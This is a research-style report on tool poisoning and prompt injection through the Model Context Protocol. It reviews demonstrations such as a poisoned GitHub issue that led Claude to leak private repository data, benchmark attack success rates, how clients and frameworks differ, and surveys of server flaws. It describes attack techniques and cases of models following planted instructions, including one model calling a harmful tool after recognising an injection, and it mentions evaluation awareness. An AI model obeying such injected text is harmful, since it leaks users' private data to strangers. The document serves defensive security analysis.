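Verifying every tool description would not protect a host from prompt injection in the content that tools return. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, demonstrated this with GitHub's official server, whose tools were not malicious. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue".

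Researchers gave Claude Desktop access to a test account with public and private repositories and hid instructions in a public issue. They asked the assistant, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The information included the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

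Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each call by default, but Invariant assumed a user who had chosen "always allow" and stopped watching the calls. It said many users do this but gave no figure. The GitHub server had correctly returned an issue that a stranger had written. Invariant stressed that the fault wasn't in the server's code, so GitHub couldn't fix it by patching the server.

On 9 April, Invariant extended its WhatsApp report with an experiment that used no malicious server. The user received a message containing instructions, and the model leaked the user's contacts. Invariant compared this kind of attack directly with tool poisoning.

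This version was somewhat harder to carry out because the instructions that had worked in a tool description failed at first, and the researchers had to adapt them to the format of a message list. They suggested that developers may have trained models to give tool results less authority than descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context, but they tested neither explanation. If the first is right, an attacker who controls a description has an advantage over one who controls only a message, so hosts have reason to be stricter about the descriptions they accept.

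### The objection about malicious installs

Many programmers doubted that tool poisoning was a new problem. In a Hacker News discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an article that repeated several of Invariant's examples, the user anaisbetts argued that none of the attacks crosses a privilege boundary. An MCP server already runs with the user's rights, so it can read an SSH key directly without tricking a model into doing so. On this view, the user's mistake was to install the server.

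The Model Context Protocol security policy is consistent with much of this reasoning for local servers that use standard input and output. It states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The official software libraries therefore don't try to protect a client from such a server. A flaw still counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it through a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox.

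The objection is strong for an unrestricted local server. It applies even to Invariant's first experiment, because Beurer-Kellner ran the server on his own machine, where it could have read the two files without involving the model. Poisoning the description might still help an attacker avoid notice, since anyone inspecting the code would find only a function that adds two numbers, but it would add little to what the program could already access. The experiment shows that the model will send the files to the server, which matters more when the server has no other way to get them.

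A remote server runs on someone else's computer and receives only what the client sends. Another user, jstanley, replied in the same discussion that a person who connects an assistant to a weather company's server doesn't expect the company to get an SSH key as well. If the assistant can read the key, a poisoned description of the weather tool could get the assistant to send it. The attack would cross a privilege boundary, because the company would gain access it didn't have before. The same is true of a local server in a sandbox, since the sandbox restricts the server's code but not the text it supplies to the model.

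Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance team that builds an assistant and connects it to the company's supplier records and to an outside service that checks bank details. The team approves the outside server without a separate security review. Later, a developer changes the description of the server's tool but not its name or visible summary. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the assistant sends the outside service a summary of thirty unpaid invoices along with the bank details.

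The outside service has no account on the finance system and can get the invoices only through the assistant. Each step looks legitimate in isolation, since the analyst has a right to see the invoices and the company has approved the connection to the service. Microsoft presents this as a scenario, not an account of one incident. It says the techniques were observed in 2026 but doesn't identify any affected organisation, so the example shows how an attack could work, but not how much harm such attacks have done.

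Some programmers considered the risk familiar, even when the tool runs on a remote server. In a June 2025 Hacker News discussion titled *Poison everywhere*, Willison advised, "Be careful what you install!" The user calrain argued that any third-party code carries the same risk. Another user, akoboldfrying, replied that people can audit local code line by line and decide when to update it, but can't do either with a program on someone else's computer. Another participant answered that web browsers deal with untrusted servers all the time.

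A browser normally prevents one website from reading a user's data on another, even when both are open at once. In the demonstrations, the host put text from different servers into one context with no comparable barrier between them. Beurer-Kellner suggested that MCP might need a similar policy for separating servers. Such a policy would make the assistant less useful, since people connect several servers to it largely so that it can combine them.

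The advice to install only trustworthy servers is also hard to follow. Beurer-Kellner points out that even people who would never knowingly install a malicious tool may install one that is useful and harmless at first. Song and colleagues tested whether people could recognise servers that were malicious from the start. They built a mock website listing four malicious MCP servers and eight harmless ones, and asked 20 participants to choose servers and then to look for the malicious ones. The participants consistently struggled. The group was small, but part of the task was easier than real life because participants knew there were malicious servers to find.

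The same researchers submitted a test server to three listing sites, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, and all three accepted it. For ethical reasons, the server did nothing harmful and its documentation explained its purpose. The researchers concluded that the sites' checks were inadequate, but the acceptance of a harmless server doesn't prove that the sites would have missed a malicious one. Users still can't safely assume that a server is trustworthy just because it appears in a public list.

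## Controlled tests of how models and clients respond to poisoned tools

Researchers measure how often tool poisoning succeeds by running many attacks under the same conditions. Each test case combines a harmless task, such as creating a file, with a set of tools, one of which has an altered definition. They give the model the task and the definitions, record what it does, and apply a fixed rule to decide whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

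An attack's measured success rate depends on how testers define success as well as on the model. Suppose a poisoned tool description tells a model to send a private file to a stranger. One team might count the attack as a success when the model writes the request to send the file, and another only when the file arrives.

### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. The researchers took the definitions of 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and added poisoned tools of their own. Language models drafted the test cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They report 1,348 test cases, although the three groups in their table add up to 1,497.

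In every case, the attack tries to make the model misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, so the model never has to call the poisoned one. The cases fall into three groups:

- The poisoned tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and a request for that function triggers a harmful call to another tool. These attacks succeeded in 36.7% of cases on average.
- The poisoned tool poses as a background process, such as a security check, and an ordinary request triggers the harmful call. The average was 26.7%.
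- The poisoned description changes an argument in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. The average was 46.7%.

Wang and colleagues think that altered arguments work best because the call otherwise matches the user's request. Invariant Labs also altered arguments in its email experiment in Cursor.

The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B without reasoning.

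Models rarely recognised an attack and refused it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these as failures because such a call is easier to notice, but in real use it could send data directly to the attacker's server. The published success rates therefore exclude some cases in which the poisoned description did influence the model.

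More capable models were often more susceptible, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction following. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, where switching on reasoning raised the rate for all four model sizes, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

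The wording of the attacks also mattered. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injection through tool results, and placed them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these instructions had a success rate of 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. The researchers suggest that the InjecAgent instructions failed because they didn't tell the model when to act.

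Stronger language did not always help the attacker. Two stock phrases often used in prompt injections raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points when added separately. One of them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for altered arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise.

### What counts as a success

Some runs end without a clear result, for instance because the model writes a malformed tool call. Suppose a team runs 100 test cases. The model does what the attacker wants in 30 and not in 50, and the other 20 end in errors. The attack success rate is 30% if errors count as failed attacks, 37.5% if they are excluded, and 50% if they count as successful attacks.

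| Treatment of the 20 errors | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 ÷ 80 | 37.5% |
| Count them as resisted attacks | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Count them as successful attacks | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |

It is reasonable to leave out errors unrelated to the attack, such as failed network connections, but misleading to leave out errors caused by the poisoned description, because those cases differ from the rest. Wang and colleagues left out invalid outputs because some models produced many of them.

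In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 software setups on 45 attack scenarios, a total of 9,720 combinations, for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They reported the overall attack success rate under all three rules for handling errors: 22.9% with errors excluded, 22.4% with errors counted as resistance, and 24.9% with errors counted as successes.

The choice of rule made little difference overall because errors were rare, but it mattered for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose rate was 0.4% under the first two rules and 13.5% under the third. Most of its errors occurred when the provider's content filter stopped the run before the model produced any output. A company that uses the model with the filter would be wrong to count those runs as successful attacks, since no harm occurred. However, the runs don't show that the model would have resisted the attack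 without the filter.

Shaikh and Montaruli also recorded how far each attack got. They gave the model a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned definitions, and a folder containing a fake secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged everything it received. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the secret to that server, and another 487 contacted it without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the software sent a tool call that served the attack, but no request reached the attacker's server.

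Counting only confirmed deliveries of the secret would lower the overall rate from 22.9% to 2.8%. This measure would be too strict because the test setup, rather than the model or the software around it, prevented contact in 1,067 runs. In those runs, the model put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only pretended to send a web request.

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by looking for physical effects. They ran 32 test cases in a sandbox, five times for each of eight models, then inspected files and server logs. They also recorded whether the model finished the user's own task. GPT-4o carried out the attack in 99.7% of runs and completed the task in 99.8%. For the other models, the attack rate ranged from 72.3% to 98.0% and task completion from 91.8% to 98.0%. A user who checked only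 whether the task was done would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that over 85% of the attacks in the MCPSecBench benchmark compromised at least one major platform. This figure is a poor measure of the risk of using any particular platform, because it can be high even if each one resists most attacks.

### Separating the client from the model

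MCPTox tested models through one simple program, but people use models through finished products that may add warnings, approval dialogs or restrictions. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven such products for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). They used poisoned tools to try to make the model read private files, record the user's activity, display a disguised link, or download and run a script. "Partial" in the table means the attack went ahead with some warning or limit.

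| Client | Model | Private files | Activity log | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
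| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The top three rows show only that the client made some difference, since those clients all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each let a different attack partly through. Continue, for example, displayed the disguised link but showed its real address when the user pointed at it. Cursor did far worse than any other client, but it also used different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to Cursor itself.

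Many of the safe results were also due to the model. Five of the seven clients, including Claude Desktop and Continue, didn't check tool descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop, Continue and Cline kept the private files safe because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read them, and the four safe results for the remote script also came from model refusals. A user who switched to a weaker model in the same client might lose that protection. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers' disguised link didn't work.

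Some of the labels are questionable. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when a user explicitly told them to, so the result may reflect the user's instruction more than the poisoned description. Huang and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded against Claude Desktop, although their table gives it one partial result. They praise Cline's consistency despite its unsafe result.

Shaikh and Montaruli separated the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software more cleanly by running the same models through different agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents. They tested eleven frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection with no framework. In nine of the twelve setups, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate varied much more between models, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

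None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. The three setups outside the main cluster differed because of unrelated design choices:

- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%, partly because it rejects two tools with the same name. That blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name.
- AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed.
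- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of code, which Shaikh and Montaruli believe bypasses some of the model's safety training.

Average rates were close across the nine similar setups, but individual models' rates varied. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was typically about 10 percentage points, and reached 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Developers who have already chosen a model would therefore learn more from testing it in the framework they plan to use than from that framework's average.

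These results are consistent with the evidence that finished clients can help, because a framework mostly passes messages along, while a client such as Claude Desktop can also warn the user and wait for an answer.

The protocol itself may also make attacks more likely to succeed. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, ran attack scenarios from older benchmarks through MCP and reported success rates 7 to 15 percentage points higher than without it. But their table compares single MCP results with ranges and upper limits from the original benchmarks, so the size of the increase is hard to verify.

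### Why results for the same model disagree

DeepSeek-R1 had an attack success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox, 90.0% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The provider may have updated the model between tests, but the attacks, tools and scoring rules also differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate also varied, from 34.3% in MCPTox to 89.3% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared to decide which model is safer.

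A low attack success rate may also mean that a model is bad at using tools. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without a poisoned tool, so their data can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks or was less able to carry them out. This also makes the finding that capable models are more susceptible harder to interpret, since a weak model may fail at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's.

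Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative, and they no longer show a simple link between capability and risk. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were all below 2%. Mistral's rate instead rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

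Explicit refusals have also become more common in at least one model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused and cited the poisoned description in 223 of 530 runs (42%), and followed the attack in eight. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the attack in ten runs, and in four of those it made the harmful call even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

Shaikh and Montaruli think the developers' investment in safety training best explains the differences between models. But they acknowledge that, because their scenarios came from published techniques, a newer model may have seen similar attacks in training and might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

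### How wording changes which tool a model picks

A tool's description can influence a model without containing any malicious instruction. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) describes a test in which models could choose between two tools with identical interfaces. Editing only one tool's description made models use that tool far more than the other.

For an attacker, a flattering tool description is less conspicuous than the poisoned tools in MCPTox, and a scan for suspicious commands might not flag it. If the attacker's server handles the user's data, the attacker only needs the model to choose that server's tool over a competitor's.

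Small changes to the wording of a tool's description can also affect whether a model uses the tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) compares three wordings of one tool's description. On problems about graphs, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs, depending on the wording. Qwen3-8B varied less, at 81%, 96% and 92%. No attacker was involved, so part of the variation in poisoning tests may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

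Moving a tool's description into the system message could also change how often a model called the tool by 24 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of problem. Hosts and model providers don't all put tool definitions in the same place, so a result from one application may not hold in another.

### What the tests leave out

All these tests start with a malicious server already connected. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time on average, but a typical user's chance of harm also depends on how likely that user is to install such a server. The average gives the 18 models roughly equal weight, although some have many more users than others.

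Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can revise one that fails. Shaikh and Montaruli cite another team's work in which attacks that adapted to their target succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed ones. A fixed set can also miss a technique that works elsewhere. None of Shaikh and Montaruli's 209 runs with text hidden in unusual Unicode characters succeeded, although Embrace The Red had earlier used invisible text to influence Claude.

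The tools are often partly simulated. Wang and colleagues used real tool definitions but scored the calls that models wrote, without checking what would have happened next. Four of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios refer to features such as live notifications but test only whether the model accepts a description's claims about them. Their runs also begin with a single user request, so they reveal little about long conversations.

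Automated benchmarks usually have no user who could stop a tool call, so the measured rates are higher than they would be with an attentive person, though perhaps not much higher than with someone who approves everything. In Liu and colleagues' tests, some DeepSeek and Claude models detected the damage themselves and tried to undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file, but a model can't undo a leak this way once a stranger has the data.

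A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the comparison of seven clients, Cursor and Cline refused to download a script from an address that was obviously an attacker's, but accepted one with an ordinary-looking name. A test that used only the obvious address would have made both look safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) among the limitations of its alignment tests.

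### Repeated attempts and newer models

An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 14% over 15 attempts and 87% over 200.

Real attempts aren't independent. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% after only eight. The rate probably rose more slowly because some scenarios were easy to exploit while in others almost every attempt failed. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the setting affected the success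 rate more than the safeguards did.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now often give results for repeated attack attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark covers 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer's graphical interface. Gray Swan built it from attacks submitted to public competitions, keeping those that worked well against several models.

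On a version of the Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reported that an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also uses the approach behind those tests to train its models, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI has retired its older tests of injection through connected services and function calls because recent models all score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

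Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark and matched or improved on Fable 5 in each of the company's prompt injection evaluations. The benchmark run included filters that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it tested the models and safeguards together.

The two companies' results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks, not 1,810, and notes that other developers' public services may include different safeguards. It also says that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because participants designed many of the attacks for those models.

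Both system cards describe indirect prompt injection as coming from content that an agent handles during a task, which fits tool results better than tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests are more relevant to poisoned descriptions, though they predate both models covered by the system cards. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed 12.4% of the attacks, about thirty times the rate for Claude Fable 5.

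## Surveys of server code and internet scans

The controlled tests can't show how likely anyone is to connect a malicious server. Several research teams have tried to find out by examining large numbers of published servers. Some read the servers' code and tool definitions, while others contact servers over the internet and record how they respond.

### How common poisoned definitions are

The best-known estimate is that 5.5% of MCP servers have poisoned tool definitions. It comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* by Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), a study of 1,899 open-source servers, but it is based on only 73 of them.

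The researchers collected the 1,899 repositories in March 2025 and excluded those with fewer than ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), which left 583. Checking for poisoning meant installing and configuring each server by hand, so they drew a random sample of 83. They used mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs, which worked on 60 servers at first and on another 13 after its developers fixed a fault. It flagged four of those 73 servers, or 5.5%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 13%.

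Hasan and colleagues say in their abstract that these servers exhibit tool poisoning, but in the body of the paper they call it "potential" tool poisoning and don't show that any of the servers was malicious.

A scanner can flag a tool description that the developer meant to be helpful. Li and Gao found suspicious tool metadata on 18 servers among roughly 31,000 listings on four sites, or about 0.06%. In five cases, the developers had told the model to call other tools, apparently unaware that this could lead to wrong calls. For example, the description of a tool for listing emails recommended another tool for clearing an email from the inbox.

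The most recent survey, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), found no openly malicious tool descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers. Kraishan downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 to find these servers, and calculates that the true rate of such descriptions is below 0.03%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner could check only the tool definitions it extracted, which came from 4,238 repositories, about a third of those it read. Counting only those repositories raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scanner would also miss disguised instructions, and because it found no malicious descriptions, Kraishan couldn't test its accuracy.

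The three surveys differ in date, scanner and population, so none establishes a definitive rate. Still, the two large ones suggest that the rate of openly malicious descriptions in public listings is much lower than 5.5%.

### The chance with ten servers

If a scanner would flag 5.5% of all servers and a user connects ten chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the ten would be flagged is 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%.

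This result is no more certain than the 5.5%. The ends of its 2% to 13% confidence interval give chances of 18% and 75%, while Li and Gao's rate gives about 0.6%. These are all chances of connecting a flagged server, which may be harmless.

Some published figures rise faster with the number of servers. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes an analysis by Golan Yosef of Pynt, which sells API security, in which the risk grows from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. If each server added an independent risk of 9%, the risk with ten would be only 61%. The higher figure makes sense only if servers are riskier together than apart, so it measures something other than the chance of picking a bad server.

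Users don't choose servers at random. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classes over half of the projects in six directories as low-value or abandoned, and Kraishan found the median server had one star. People are more likely to install a server from a company they know or one their host recommends. Their choices are also related, because a company may approve the same ten servers for every employee, in which case one bad server reaches the whole staff. Attackers also try to make their servers look like the ones people want.

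Choosing a popular server offers only limited protection. In Kraishan's census, the scanner reported a serious flaw in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and in 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, with no steady trend in between. The security company TrendAI reached a similar conclusion about 9,695 servers in *Stars Don't Save You*, which also found that even directories' "verified" badges were not a reliable sign of security.

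### Conventional flaws in server code

Hasan and colleagues could check all 583 servers for conventional flaws because the code analyser SonarQube reads a program without running it. It reported flaws in 42 servers, or 7.2%. The most common flaw, a password or access key left in the code, affected 3.6% of servers. SonarQube reported no flaws in the official servers, which companies maintain for their own products.

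In a census of servers, Kraishan used 31 patterns to search for eight classes of flaw, including tool poisoning. Code scanners raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand from each class except tool poisoning, then multiplied the share of servers flagged by the share of findings that were real.

| Flaw | Servers flagged | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
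| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetching any web address supplied | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |

The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, but at the measured accuracy only about 25 of them have the flaw. With the same correction across all the serious classes, the share of affected servers falls from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%.

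These figures could still be too low. The correction removes false alarms without adding the flaws that the scanner missed, and Kraishan found real problems in two of 120 files that the scanner had passed. The eight classes also don't include flaws that allow file paths to lead outside a permitted folder. One person did all the checking, so another reviewer might have judged some cases differently.

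Other scanners are no more reliable. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different servers and prepared more than 37,000 of them to be tested while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but they often disagreed with each other, and fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. Because one server can set off several alerts, the share of incorrect alerts doesn't show how many servers were wrongly rated as risky.

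TrendAI's *Hunt Them All* describes how AI models were used to search more than 19,000 repositories for flaws. Only 4.1% of the flaws that the models reported were exploitable. Most of these were SQL injection, remote code execution and access to files outside the permitted folder. TrendAI estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw. Kraishan's 7.6% and SonarQube's 7.2% fall in that range, but the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate because the three surveys looked for different things. Kraishan's total consists mostly of servers open to the network, and SonarQube's most common finding was an exposed key.

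### Servers that strangers can reach

Internet scans can find servers that are running, which a survey of code can't do. The security company Censys, which scans the internet for connected systems, began looking for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. By 28 April it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses in 56 countries, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The probe connected to each service and requested a list of its tools, and 11,379 services returned at least one tool definition without requiring authentication.

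The number of services is larger than the number of distinct products. One address hosted 177 services, and 43% of all services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other. The total passed 21,000 by 6 May, but the scan was less than two weeks old, so part of the increase probably came from wider coverage. The risk management company Bitsight had earlier counted roughly 1,000 servers without authorization, as SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported in December. The two companies may have searched differently, so the difference between their counts isn't a reliable measure of growth.

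Censys inferred what the services do from the names of their tools. It classed 687 as able to control a computer, and around 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. But Censys never called a tool, so it doesn't know how many work or whether some require a password when called. A reachable service may also be a demonstration or a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers. One that seemed to publish a company's production keys was most likely a decoy. Censys labelled only one server as openly malicious. That server's tool descriptions closely resembled those that Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits had published, and Censys took it for a deliberate example.

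Other researchers have looked more closely at authentication. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers and found only one mistake when they rechecked a random 100. They divided the servers into three groups:

- 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication.
- 30.45% used OAuth.
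- 29.00% used a fixed token or API key.

Most of the open servers that the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates how many organisations have left something valuable exposed. One sampled server, however, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, the team could test only those that let clients register automatically, and it left out 316 that had strict company access controls, so better-protected servers were less likely to be in the sample. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers tested, which gives some support to the maintainers' decision in July to deprecate Dynamic Client Registration.

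In *Exposed by Design* (July 2026), the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested how 414 of them behaved rather than only listing their tools, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. These tests provide stronger evidence than a tool's name or a pattern in its code. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key, as many did in Zhou and colleagues' survey. Servers that require a login are also harder to test, which may have raised the figure.

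Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. A count from a single day therefore includes many short-lived experiments that users are unlikely to depend on.

### How often servers change

Kraishan's census also gives some idea of how often servers change after users have accepted them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

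Most of these changes may be harmless. For example, a corrected spelling mistake in a server's description counts as a silent change. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't show how often the text that reaches the model has changed. The rate of changed definitions could be higher or lower than 40.6%.

The registry can show that a server has kept its name but moved to a different web host, which is the closest it comes to recording a change after approval. Kraishan found 370 such servers, or 4.2%, and thinks most of the moves were routine. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

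Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious flaw in their code. Kraishan attributes both to careless development. If so, frequent changes could help a security team decide which servers to inspect first, even if the changes themselves do no harm.

### Ordinary tools in harmful combinations

A server can add to a user's risk even if it has no flaw. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, for example, the assistant read a stranger's text, fetched private information and published it. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted the tools that can perform one of these three steps. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from three public lists, selecting only servers that came as ready-to-run packages.

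The researchers used a language model to read the tools' descriptions and help narrow the list to 5,666 candidates. They then tested the candidates in a real host, and three reviewers checked the results. The tests confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, and a few could do more than one. The true share is probably higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't obtain.

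The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2%. Having such a tool does not by itself make a server vulnerable, since a tool for sending email is supposed to send data out. Only two servers had all three abilities, so in almost every case the danger depends on what else the user has connected, and reviewing servers one at a time would miss it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten three-tool combinations, ten times each, with approval requests switched off. Private data leaked at least once with nine of the combinations, and in 36 of the 100 attempts. In a separate test of one common combination across five clients, results varied widely by model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually leaked the data.

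### Servers missing from the surveys

All these surveys cover only servers that outsiders can find. A company's private servers don't appear in public registries, and a firewall hides them from internet scans. Scans also miss local servers that use standard input and output, because those never listen for network connections. Private servers may hold more valuable data than public ones, but fewer strangers can reach them, so it isn't clear whether their users face more or less risk.

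Even within the official registry, Kraishan couldn't obtain code for 33.7% of servers. Most had no public repository that Kraishan could read, and closed-source servers may have different flaws from open ones.

A census of the official registry may also miss malicious servers, because attackers can spread them without listing them there. SecurityBrief covers research by the security company Island on a campaign of around 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or as "skills", another kind of add-on for AI agents. The attackers used copied projects and lookalike identities to get people and agents to install them. A census could therefore find no poisoned descriptions in the registry while users were installing malicious software from elsewhere.

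## Vulnerability reports and incidents

Surveys can count flaws in published code, but they seldom show whether a flaw reached a product that people depend on or harmed anyone. Vulnerability reports provide better evidence. A flaw reported through the usual channels gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and usually a severity score out of 10. The number confirms that a product had the flaw, but not that an attacker used it. Evidence of real attacks is scarcer. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a separate catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, and companies and researchers sometimes publish accounts of incidents.

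Even official lists can fail to distinguish staged experiments from real attacks. The NSA's guidance of May 2026 gives examples of MCP risks that "have been identified and/or exploited in the real world", and one of them is Invariant Labs' staged WhatsApp experiment.

### Missing authentication and input validation

Most published MCP flaws are of types that security teams knew about long before language models. The table lists cases in which a program failed to check who was calling it or what it had received. The reports describe what an attacker could have done, but none names a victim.

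| Component | Missing check | Fix |
|---|---|---|
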